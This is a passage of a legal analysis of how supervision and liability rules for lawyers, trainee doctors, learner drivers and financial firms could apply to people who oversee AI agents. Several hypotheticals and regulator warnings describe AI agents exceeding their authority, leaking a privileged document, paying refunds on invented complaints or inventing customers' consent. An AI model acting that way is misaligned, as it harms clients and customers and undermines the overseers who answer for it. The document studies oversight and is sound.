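In June 2025, the Supreme Court of Arkansas published for comment proposed text for the preamble to its rules. The text would permit "non-human assistance", including AI, but using it would not "excuse or mitigate" any resulting violation. Like California's AB 316, the proposal would remove an excuse but would not itself put anyone in breach.

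California treats the AI agent as a tool. A footnote in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the lawyer's own duty of competence, separate from the rules on supervising people. On that view, a bad brief drafted by an AI agent counts as the lawyer's own work. The guidance makes lawyers "fully responsible" for whatever AI helps them produce, but discipline still requires fault, because California's competence rule punishes only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated.

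The choice of label matters most when a lawyer's defense is that she trusted the work. A partner may reasonably rely on a paralegal who has tracked deadlines without error for ten years. If the AI agent is a tool, the partner needs to understand how it works and fails, and the guidance requires her to reassess it periodically because updates can change its behavior. A good record with last year's version is therefore a weaker defense than a good record with the same paralegal.

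Some tasks may be off limits however good the supervision is. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a proposed Florida opinion would bar AI agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring. Under that opinion, a lawyer who let an AI agent negotiate a settlement would be at fault for delegating the task at all, even if she had watched every message.

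### Must a lawyer audit every step?

California's attempt to write formal rules has produced the clearest objection to this approach. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider turning its AI guidance into rules, and to consider AI agents as well. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reports that the bar's ethics committee approved a first draft on March 13, 2026. In that draft, a comment to the competence rule would have required lawyers to review and independently verify any AI output they used in representing a client.

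Joe Stephens, who works for a legal technology company, criticized that wording in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026). An AI agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief and draft a reply will plan, search, correct itself and write, making many decisions that no lawyer sees. If the lawyer has to verify only the final draft, errors in those hidden steps may survive, but having to verify every step would mean redoing the work by hand, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. Stephens also asks who counts as the supervising lawyer when a system runs overnight, and warns that some lawyers will ignore rules they can't follow.

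Suppose the AI agent reads 60 cases overnight and cites 12 of them. A lawyer can open all 12 in a couple of hours and confirm that each exists and supports the point. That check will not reveal a binding case that the agent read and wrongly set aside. The lawyer would have to repeat the research to find it.

However, a partner who receives a memo from a junior associate has the same problem. Partners do not usually reread everything the associate read. They ask how she searched, check the most important points closely and rely on what they know of her work. Rule 5.1 requires only reasonable efforts of the partner. Stephens's dilemma is severe only if the rule requires more of a lawyer who supervises an AI agent than of one who supervises a person.

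A second reply is to supervise what the AI agent may do as well as what it writes. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that once AI can act, lawyers must control what it is allowed to do. A firm can keep an AI agent out of other clients' files and block it from sending anything outside the firm without anyone having to read its intermediate steps. Such limits are also the only useful protection against some kinds of harm. If the agent emails a privileged document to an opponent while preparing a flawless brief, reviewing the brief would come too late to prevent the disclosure.

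Testing an AI tool can replace some of the checking of its work. ABA Formal Opinion 512 discusses a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If she has already read a smaller set of contracts herself and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, she need not necessarily read all the rest.

The California committee made some concessions in the version it approved on June 12, which appears in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revised comment on competence would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs, but would explicitly require them to verify only the legal authorities they cite. Other amendments would require managers to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and supervisors to instruct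 nonlawyer staff in using AI. The second round of comments closed on August 6, and the amendments were apparently still proposals in early December.

Stephens's objection still applies to the bar's guidance, which its trustees approved in May. The guidance keeps lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings" and requires more oversight of systems with more autonomy. Read literally, this means lawyers would save the least labor with the AI agents designed to save the most. A lawyer using an AI agent to sort 5,000 documents would have to review and approve at least 5,000 decisions. Requiring approval for decisions that could hurt a client and checking a sample of the rest would be more sensible, but the guidance doesn't clearly permit that.

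California has settled the matter by statute, at least for citations. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes Senate Bill 574, which is in force from January 1, 2027. The bill forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI or to file papers with citations they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering every citation, whether it came from AI, an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. A lawyer could no longer defend herself by saying that she had a competent paralegal and a sensible checking system.

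### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Court papers need a signature, and in US federal courts Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure fixes what it means. By signing, filing or later relying on a paper, a lawyer certifies four things:

- She has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- The legal arguments have support in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it.
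- The factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Any denials of fact are justified by the evidence, or reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies it to the best of her knowledge "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The notes to an earlier revision of the rule list circumstances that may count, including how much time she had and whether she depended on another lawyer. Because she promises that she has checked the paper, and does not guarantee that it is correct, a court can find that she kept her promise even if the paper is wrong.

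New York's state courts may have gone further. According to Legal AI Governance, an online tracker of such rules, under a rule in effect since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a paper there certifies that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other AI-generated material. If courts read the rule literally, a careful lawyer who missed one fake case would have certified something false.

For a few years, the federal rule allowed courts to sanction only the individual lawyer who signed a baseless filing, not the lawyer's firm. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had signed papers on his firm's behalf that included a forgery claim with no factual basis, and the trial judge made the firm pay part of a $100,000 sanction. The US Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. The rule allowed sanctions on the person who signed, which Justice Scalia took to mean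 the individual lawyer. He thought the rule was meant to impress on each signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", and that a lawyer who knew the firm would share the penalty might check less carefully. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought judges should be free to sanction firms as well, which would encourage them to monitor their lawyers.

Marshall's view prevailed four years later. Since 1993, Rule 11 has required courts to hold a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees, absent exceptional circumstances. The committee that wrote the amendment justified this by established principles of agency, the basis of vicarious liability. It kept the signer's personal duty and expected that courts would still usually sanction the signer. The rule therefore combines two of the positions on AI agents. The individual answers for not checking, and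 the firm shares the penalty without proof that its managers were careless.

### Lawyers who signed work they had not checked

Courts in 2025 had many chances to apply these ideas to filings with citations invented by AI. The clearest example of delegated work is *Garner v. Kadince*, which the Utah Court of Appeals decided in May. An unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT to draft a petition that cited a nonexistent case. The lawyer, Richard Bednar, signed it without checking it, and his firm had no policy on AI. The court ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees for the petition and the hearing, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. It accepted that he had not written the false citation, but held that lawyers must check that their filings are accurate.

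In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming about a hoverboard fire, Rudwin Ayala used his firm's AI platform to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. Two other lawyers had allowed their signatures on the motion without reading it. The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined the other two $1,000 each, and did not accept trust in a colleague as a substitute for reading the document. The difference in penalties seems right, since Ayala created the problem and the other two failed to catch it.

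Courts have treated firms less consistently. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawyer at Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to motions, and a colleague filed the motions without checking the additions. An Alabama federal judge publicly reprimanded both lawyers and the practice leader whose name was on the motions, disqualified all three from the case, and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and in her view had acted reasonably. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline, and a second firm put the material into a joint brief without knowing where it came from. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. A special master in California ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 but did not sanction the individual lawyers, who had candidly admitted their mistakes.

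A firm with good policies can therefore escape even when its lawyers do not, as Rule 5.3(a) would suggest.

These decisions are weaker guides to AI agents than they may look. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, so it was easy to say what the signers should have done. Nobody in these cases had to decide whether an AI agent had chosen the best of several sound arguments, or had overlooked a document among thousands.

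### The trainee barrister in *Ayinde*

In England's leading decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or who rely on others who have done so, must check the results against authoritative sources. The judges said this was no different from a lawyer's responsibility when relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister (a trainee courtroom advocate).

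Sarah Forey was still a pupil barrister when she drafted and signed a homeless man's claim against a London council. The claim cited five cases that did not exist. Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity, had hired her, and its solicitor Victor Amadigwe was supervising a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain. When the council's lawyer wrote that he could not find the cases, Forey drafted a reply dismissing the problem as citation errors. Amadigwe told Hussain to change "I" to "we" and send it. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. A two-judge court then considered whether to do more.

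Hussain's case shows how misleading the visible record can be. Her name was on the email, so she appeared to have written it. Her innocence became clear only when the client gave up his right to keep communications with his lawyers confidential. The judges could then see internal emails and notes of calls, which showed that she had referred everything to Amadigwe or Forey and followed instructions. The court found that she was "not at fault in any way".

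Amadigwe's situation was almost exactly the one Rule 5.3(c) describes, though English rules applied. It had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist, and the court had no reason to suspect him of deliberately misleading anyone. But the council's letter had put him on notice, and he did too little about it. The court referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and asked it to look at how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent for the work.

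Forey denied using AI. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, though carelessness alone would not. They still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of unanswered questions about the people who had trained her, allocated work to her and "signed off" her pupillage. She said nobody had checked any of her written work. Her chambers disputed that she had been inadequately supervised, and the court did not resolve the dispute. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and asked it to examine her supervisors' part in what happened, which proceedings against Forey alone could not have dealt with.

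In a second case the court heard at the same time, the client had done the research with AI and his solicitor had submitted it to a judge without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It also warned managing partners and heads of chambers that in future cases it would ask whether they had taken practical measures to prevent such misuse.

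### *Mazur* and supervision by sampling

*Ayinde* left open how closely a lawyer must watch delegated work that is routine and usually right. The Court of Appeal addressed this in a case that did not involve AI. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorized people may "carry on the conduct of litigation" in England and Wales, which includes starting a court claim, and anyone else who does it commits a crime. In September 2025 a High Court judge held that unqualified staff could assist a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Unqualified staff at many firms and law centers had been conducting litigation under supervision for years.

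The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on March 31 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Sir Colin Birss distinguished the tasks of litigation from responsibility for them. An unqualified employee may do any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, provided the solicitor keeps the responsibility and properly directs and supervises the work. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, initially argued that a solicitor must approve the papers before every new claim, but the court rejected that. Some work will need approval beforehand, but for routine matters it may be enough for the solicitor to meet the employee regularly and check a sample of her work.

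The supervision has to be real. For Lady Justice Andrews, the question is whether the employee is "in truth" acting for the solicitor. If not, the employee commits an offence. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) goes further and warns that the solicitor would commit one too. It advises firms to keep full records of how they supervise, since telling staff that "my door is always open" is unlikely to be enough. The SRA has since rewritten its guidance to accept the court's approach, expanding it from nine pages to 24 (Legal Futures, *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*).

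The judgment concerns people, and it would be a stretch to read it as allowing an AI agent to start claims. But it is the best authority that a standing permission can be compatible with proper supervision. California's guidance is stricter about court papers and forbids lawyers to let an AI system file any that a lawyer has not reviewed and approved.

Whether sampling is reasonable depends on the errors it is supposed to catch. Suppose a solicitor's AI agent prepares 400 simple debt claims a month and the solicitor reads 20 of them at random. If the agent miscalculates the interest in 80 claims, she is about 99% likely to see at least one mistake. If it names the wrong debtor in four claims, she has only about a 19% chance of seeing one, and four people may receive claims for money they do not owe. A solicitor who relied on sampling alone to check the debtor's name would have a poor defense,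 because software could compare every name with the client's records at little cost.

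## How medicine, driving instruction and finance divide blame between trainee and supervisor

The rules for lawyers mostly concern what the supervisor did. When a trainee doctor or learner driver injures someone, a court also has to decide how much skill to expect from a beginner. If the supervisor failed to catch the beginner's mistake, the court may have to divide the loss between them. Financial regulators have a similar problem with traders, and now with AI agents.

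### A junior doctor asks for a check

Martin Wilsher was born nearly three months early in an English hospital in 1978 and needed extra oxygen to survive. Too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, so the staff had to measure the level in his blood through a catheter, a thin tube, in an artery. A junior doctor mistakenly put the catheter into a vein, where readings are lower. He asked a senior registrar to check the X-ray, which showed where the tube was. The registrar missed the mistake, and when he replaced the catheter some hours later, he put the new one into a vein too. The staff gave the baby too much oxygen, and he became almost completely blind.

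In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the registrar had been negligent and the junior had not. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017), the case established that courts judge a hospital doctor by the post the doctor holds, such as a junior post in a specialized unit, regardless of how long the doctor has held it. The junior met this standard because, as Lord Justice Glidewell explained, part of an inexperienced doctor's skill is knowing when to ask for help.

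Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson disagreed about the standard. He thought it unfair to blame a doctor for lacking experience that the post was supposed to provide. In his view, a health authority that staffed a unit with people without the necessary skill could itself be liable to the patient.

In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the House of Lords overturned the family's victory and ordered a new trial on causation, because excess oxygen was only one of several things that could have blinded the baby. The decision left the standard of care unchanged, and the Court of Appeal applied it again in 2017 to a case from the same hospital. A junior doctor in the emergency department had failed to find out that parents had brought their infant in because of abnormal eye movements. According to New Law Journal, the court treated taking a patient's history as a core skill that every hospital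 doctor should have, so being junior did not excuse the doctor.

An AI agent that stops to ask for approval is in a position like the junior's, and the person who approves its request would be in the registrar's. But the registrar deserved the blame because he knew more than the junior, it was his job to check, and the X-ray in front of him showed the mistake. If the refund agent has misread the delivery record, nothing on the clerk's screen shows the mistake. She may also get 300 requests a day, while the registrar had one catheter to check.

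The two situations also differ in who pays. Both doctors worked for the same health authority, so shifting the fault from one to the other did not affect the patient's compensation. If a developer could escape liability by showing that its AI agent had asked for approval, the loss would move to another company, and developers would have a reason to add approval prompts even if nobody could answer them properly.

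### How resident doctors earn independence

*Wilsher* concerns blame after an injury. American hospitals also have rules about how much a trainee may do beforehand. A resident is a qualified doctor training in a specialty, and ACGME, which accredits US residency programs, calls "graded authority and responsibility" a core tenet of that training. LSU GME, the office for residency training at Louisiana State University, describes several levels of supervision:

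- **Direct supervision:** the supervising doctor is with the resident, or follows the care as it happens through a video or similar link.
- **Indirect supervision:** the supervisor is not watching but is immediately available to give guidance and to take over direct supervision.
- **Oversight:** the supervisor reviews the work and gives feedback after the patient has received the care.

First-year residents in the hospital must work under faculty or more senior residents. The program director and faculty decide when a resident may do more, based on evaluations of observable behavior in each area of competence, according to LSU GME's *IV. Educational Program*. ACGME's rules also require residents to know the limits of their authority, and programs to specify which events require a resident to contact a supervisor. A faculty member must supervise a resident long enough to judge what the resident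 can safely do.

Approving a single refund by an AI agent is like direct supervision of a medical trainee, and giving the agent standing permission to issue refunds is closer to oversight. In medicine, however, someone has to observe the trainee's work before relaxing supervision. Experienced users of Claude Code also give it more freedom, but a user can become comfortable with an AI agent without ever checking the kind of task that later goes wrong.

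### A learner driver and the friend who taught her

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston was taking driving lessons from a friend, Mr Nettleship, who had first checked that her insurance covered passengers. She turned a bend, he told her to straighten the wheel, and she panicked. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to turn the wheel himself, but he was too late. The car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, fracturing his knee.

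When Mr Nettleship sued Mrs Weston, she argued that the court should expect less of a learner and that he had accepted the risk by getting into the car. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Lord Denning said that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough", and that she had to drive as well as a driver with skill and experience. PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston* quotes his reason that a common standard "eliminates the personal equation". Lord Justice Megaw worried about where allowances for inexperience would stop. University of Cambridge's *Video Three Exploration*, a teaching note, mentions his comparison with a young surgeon and a newly qualified solicitor. Knowing about the risk did not amount to consent. Mr Nettleship would have had to agree to give up any claim, and his question about insurance suggested he had not.

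Mrs Weston was liable for only half of her instructor's damages, as a later court noted in *Hinkson v Holder*. The two had been controlling the car together, he also had a duty to take care, and there was little to show that either was more to blame. The reduction applied only to the instructor's own injuries, so a pedestrian hit by the car could have recovered everything from Mrs Weston.

Lord Denning admitted that the learner driver was not morally at fault. She was liable partly because she had insurance, and he thought courts were beginning to ask, "On whom should the risk fall?" This reasoning is close to the argument for vicarious liability. It also explains how the court could hold a nervous beginner to such a demanding standard, since she would not have to pay the damages herself.

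English judges still use the case. i-law's *Road traffic accidents and contributory negligence* (2026) reports that in *Haines v Talbot* (2026), a High Court judge extended the earlier case's principle to an inexperienced driver who made a serious error while topping up her car's oil.

Under this rule, a business could not ask for leniency on the ground that its AI agent was new. The instructor's half of the blame is harder to apply to an approver. Mr Nettleship sat beside the driver, could see the lamp post coming, and had a handbrake. An approver who learns of a payment after it has been made has no such control. An AI agent's log may also show which of several people could have prevented the harm, and a court with that evidence has less reason to split the blame equally.

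### The American safe harbor for supervisors

Under section 15(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize a brokerage firm or an individual supervisor who has "failed reasonably to supervise" someone who then breaks the securities laws. The statute also contains a safe harbor, which is a set of conditions that guarantees protection to anyone who meets them. A supervisor has not failed if:

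1. there were procedures, and a system for applying them, that one would reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable; and
2. the supervisor reasonably carried out their own duties under those procedures, with no reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with them.

Suppose a broker makes unauthorized trades in a client's account. Her manager is protected if he reviewed the daily exception reports as the firm's procedures required and she hid the trades by falsifying the client's consent. He loses that protection if he ignored two earlier complaints from the client, however good the written procedures were.

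In 1992, the SEC penalized three top executives at Salomon Brothers for failing to supervise Paul Mozer, who ran the bank's government bond trading. They had learned in April 1991 that Mozer had submitted a false bid in a US Treasury auction. For months they neither investigated properly nor restricted his work, and he broke the rules again. John Gutfreund, the chairman, had to pay $100,000 and accept a bar on running a securities firm again.

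This test suits standing permissions quite well. A manager could limit what the AI agent may spend, set up alerts, read them, and avoid liability for a loss that these controls had little chance of catching. But because many agents are copies of the same model, a warning about the model applies to all of them. If the developer announces that a model sometimes invents customers' consent, every supervisor of an agent built on it has reason to be suspicious, even if their own copy has a clean record.

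The statute's wording is an obstacle here too, because it refers to supervising "another person" who commits a violation. If an AI agent places an unlawful trade, the SEC may treat the trade as the firm's own violation. The firm could not then use the safe harbor, which covers only charges of supervising someone else inadequately.

### "Reasonable steps" in British finance

The UK's senior managers regime identifies the responsible individual before anything goes wrong. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of how AI may change consumer finance, describes how it works. A firm assigns responsibility for parts of its business to named senior managers, asks the regulator to approve each one, and records their responsibilities in a formal document. The managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas.

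To penalize a manager under this duty, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An earlier version would have required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

The regime's conduct rules also require reasonable steps from people who rely on a supplier's technology. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the platform's supplier was ready. Someone who approves the deployment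 of an AI agent based on a vendor's assurances would be in much the same position.

For AI, a firm must first work out which manager is responsible. Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulators see no need for a dedicated AI role, and that in many firms attention will probably fall on the head of operations, who normally runs the technology. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the objection that managers cannot answer for systems they do not fully understand, and the FCA's reply that it is reasonable to expect them to understand the systems. This can be fair to ask of an executive who can postpone a deployment until someone explains the system, but an employee who has to use it from Monday cannot wait for an explanation.

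### What financial regulators said about AI agents

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* on December 9, 2025. It was FINRA's first annual report to focus on AI agents. FINRA warned of agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority, are hard to audit or mishandle sensitive data, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

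Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's suggestions for monitoring generative AI include logging prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used and when. Without that record, a supervisor cannot show that the version of an AI agent that caused a problem was the one that passed its tests. DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's report as a warning against setting up an AI tool and forgetting about it. FINRA encouraged firms to set up supervision for AI agents but did not write new rules for them.

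The FCA has also declined to write AI-specific rules. Mills, who finished his review in July 2026, adapted Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy to examine how well existing regulation works at each one. He found that the senior managers regime works well as long as a human decides. Once the human only approves what the AI has prepared, accountability is still clear on paper but oversight becomes harder. When the human only observes, "meaningful human control" is likely to be hard to prove. No firm that took part in the review wanted to change the regime, but many wanted to know what counted as reasonable steps, and Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this.

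On October 19 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on topics including governance and accountability. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes them as a way to help firms apply the existing rules. The lawyer David Rundle said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers expected the FCA to act over failings in the use of AI that it had found at more than 200 firms. If Rundle and these lawyers are both right, some managers will face enforcement before they have clear guidance on what they should have done.

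The FCA's statement on AI agents followed in late November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility for compliance stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm and its leadership, rather than the employee who gave approval, should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time.

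### The three settings compared

| | Medicine | Driving | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard?** | Courts, according to the doctor's post; accreditors and hospitals set the rules for training | Courts, which expect a competent driver | Legislatures and regulators |
| **Does testing earn autonomy?** | Yes, gradually, through observed work | Yes, all at once, by passing a driving test | Partly: US brokers take exams, and UK regulators approve senior managers |
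| **Can the supervisor intervene in time?** | Often, if present; not if reviewing afterwards | Sometimes, by taking the controls | Seldom for a single trade; more often through limits and alerts |
| **Is good supervision a complete defense?** | For the supervisor; the hospital still answers for a negligent trainee | For the instructor; the learner is still liable | For the individual supervisor; the firm may still be liable |

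The standard is probably the easiest of these to apply to AI agents. A court could ask what the post requires, as in *Wilsher*, and compare the refund agent with a competent refund clerk, without having to decide how experienced the software is.

### Testing something that changes overnight

A company can test an AI agent many more times than a hospital can test a resident. To be 95% confident that its agent makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 refunds, the retailer needs about 30,000 realistic trial refunds with no serious mistakes. No resident could perform a procedure that many times under supervision, but the retailer can run the trials on copies of the agent without sending anyone money. One set of tests can then cover every identical copy.

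But an update can immediately make the test result out of date. A manager who then leaves the old permission in place has in effect promoted a new trainee on the previous trainee's record. The retailer could delay updates until it has repeated the tests, or return the agent to closer supervision after each update. If the developer controls the updates and does not announce them, the retailer can do neither, and it would be unfair to treat the manager's earlier sign-off as approval of the new version.

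Copying also makes a missed fault more harmful. A resident who misunderstands a dosage chart endangers her own patients, but an AI agent with the same misunderstanding could endanger patients at every hospital that uses it at once. Supervisors at each hospital might see only one or two odd cases and have no reason to suspect a pattern. The developer is better placed to notice the pattern if the hospitals report these cases to it.

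### Stopping it in time, and what happens if nobody can

Mr Nettleship reached for the handbrake but was too late. Supervisors of AI agents usually have even less time, so the system has to be designed to let them intervene. The retailer could hold refunds over $100 for an hour, which would give the manager time to cancel them. Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to use stronger controls where an action is valuable or matters greatly to a customer. Hospitals already do something similar when they require a resident to call a supervisor about particular events. But the employee who approves refunds generally cannot add a delay, so a rule that blamed her for failing to intervene would hold her responsible for how somebody else designed the system.

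Discipline is harder to reproduce with AI agents. A hospital can hold back a resident, an examiner can fail a learner, and a regulator can bar a broker, so the trainee bears some of the consequences. An AI agent has no license to lose. The only license at stake may belong to the doctor, lawyer or senior manager who signed off, so a regulator looking for someone to discipline will naturally turn to that person. The senior managers regime makes this more defensible, because the manager accepted responsibility in advance and has authority over the system. A clerk who approves refunds usually hasn't accepted that responsibility and has no comparable authority.

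The last row of the table creates the biggest difficulty. Good supervision can protect a doctor, an instructor or a broker's manager without leaving the victim uncompensated, because the trainee may still be liable and the trainee's employer or insurer can pay. When the supervisor of an AI agent did everything right, there may be no trainee to hold liable. Extending the supervisor's defense to AI agents is fair to the person who signed, but the victim then needs a claim against the deployer or a source of insurance. British law has required drivers to insure against injuring other road users since the 1930s. Mills notes that insurance products for AI are emerging, but a retailer can generally deploy a refund agent without buying one.

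## The view that the wrong lies in handing over power: negligent entrustment and negligent hiring

A supervisor can watch an AI agent carefully and still have been wrong to give it access. If the head of operations sees a refund agent pay out on invented complaints in testing and connects it to the payment system anyway, she makes her mistake before there is anything to supervise. The law has long covered similar mistakes by people who lend cars, sell guns, hire staff and keep dogs. Liability usually depends on whether they knew enough to refuse. Under a few rules, however, a person who lends a car or signs for a driver is liable for the driver's carelessness whatever they knew.

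### What the injured person has to prove

American courts take the test for negligent entrustment mostly from two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's older summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under § 308, it is negligent to let someone use a thing, or engage in an activity, that you control if you know or should know that they are likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. Section 390 covers anyone who supplies an object to a person they know or have reason to know is likely to use it dangerously, because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". Between them, the sections require four things:

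1. **Control.** The defendant could have withheld the thing.
2. **An unfit user.** The person who received it was likely to use it dangerously.
3. **Knowledge.** The defendant knew of the unfitness, or had enough information to realize it.
4. **Harm flowing from the unfitness.** If a man lends his car to a friend with failing eyesight and the friend misses a stop sign, the lender may be liable. If a sound tire bursts and the car leaves the road, he is not, even though the friend should not have been driving.

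Courts have read "supplying" broadly. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a woman gave her grandnephew money to buy a car. There was evidence that she knew he had no license and had failed the driving test several times, and that someone had told her he abused alcohol and drugs. He crashed and seriously injured the plaintiff. The Vermont Supreme Court let a jury decide whether she was liable, even though she had never owned the car. It also allowed the claim against the dealer who sold it.

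*Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) shows how specific a warning can be. Janet Delana called a Missouri gun shop, named her daughter, said her daughter was severely mentally ill and begged the shop not to sell her a gun. Two days later the shop sold the daughter one, and within about an hour she had killed her father. The shop argued that a seller gives up control and so cannot "entrust" anything. But the shop had control before the sale, which was when it mattered. The Missouri Supreme Court rejected the shop's argument and let the claim go ahead.

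### Negligent hiring, and keeping someone on

An employer can make the same mistake with a person. Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. An employer is negligent in selecting someone if it hires them despite a risk it knew about or should have found out about, and in retaining them if it learns of the risk later and does nothing.

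In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), a Minnesota landlord hired an apartment manager with a record of violent crime, did little to check his background, and gave him a passkey. The manager used the passkey to enter a tenant's home and raped her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the landlord. It held that how thoroughly an employer must check an applicant depends on the risk the job creates, so someone who will hold keys to tenants' homes needs a more thorough check than someone who will mow the lawn.

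The rape was not part of the manager's job. Negligent hiring can therefore cover conduct outside the scope of employment, which vicarious liability often does not. Applying negligent hiring to an AI agent would avoid most of the dispute between Lior and Yao about whether software can go on a frolic, because the question would be why anyone gave this agent this access.

In some states, a claimant would first have to show that the AI agent itself committed a wrong, which is also the obstacle to vicarious liability. In *Schoff v. Combined Insurance* (1999), for example, the Iowa Supreme Court held that an employer is not liable for negligent supervision or training unless the employee's own conduct was actionable. Section 7.05, however, refers only to the agent's "conduct". The institute's earlier Restatement of Agency was even more accommodating, because its § 213 covered negligence in employing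 "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work, and an AI agent is surely an instrumentality even if it may not be a person.

### When handing over, or signing, is enough

California comes close to imposing liability for a signature alone. Under section 17707 of its Vehicle Code, whoever signs a minor's application for a driver's license takes on the minor's civil liability for careless or wrongful driving. The injured person does not have to show that the signer knew of any bad habit. A mother who signs is liable even if she taught her son well and had every reason to trust him.

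The legislature also limited parents' liability. Section 17709 caps the signer's liability at tens of thousands of dollars per accident, far below the cost of a serious crash. A parent who loses confidence in the driver can ask the state to cancel the license. Under section 17710, the signer is not liable for driving the minor does as someone else's agent or employee, such as delivering pizzas.

In Florida, a car owner who voluntarily lets someone else drive is liable for that person's carelessness, even if lending the car was sensible. The state's courts have treated cars as a "dangerous instrumentality" since *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), and they later extended the doctrine to golf carts and farm tractors. For an individual who lends a car, a statute caps this liability at $100,000 for one person's injuries, $300,000 for everyone injured in the accident and $50,000 for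 property damage. If the driver is underinsured, the owner can owe up to $500,000 more for economic losses, such as medical bills. The caps don't protect an owner who was personally negligent. Since 2005, federal law has exempted car rental companies from this kind of liability unless they were at fault themselves.

Both rules still require that a driver drove badly, so neither would apply to an AI agent without some change. But California's rule is the closest that existing law comes to the idea that whoever signs should pay, and its details make a good argument against treating an employee's click that way. The parent is told what the signature means, has capped liability, and can withdraw. The clerk who approves refunds has no cap on her liability for negligence and cannot take away the AI agent's access. Most importantly, California does not hold the parent liable while the child is working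 for someone else, and the AI agent is working for the retailer the whole time.

A legislature could still copy the idea for deployers. A company might register an AI agent, accept liability without proof of fault up to a fixed sum, and insure against it. The company's liability for its own carelessness would stay unlimited, as the Florida owner's does.

### Is the AI agent the car or the driver?

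Entrustment involves a thing and somebody who receives it, and an AI agent could be either.

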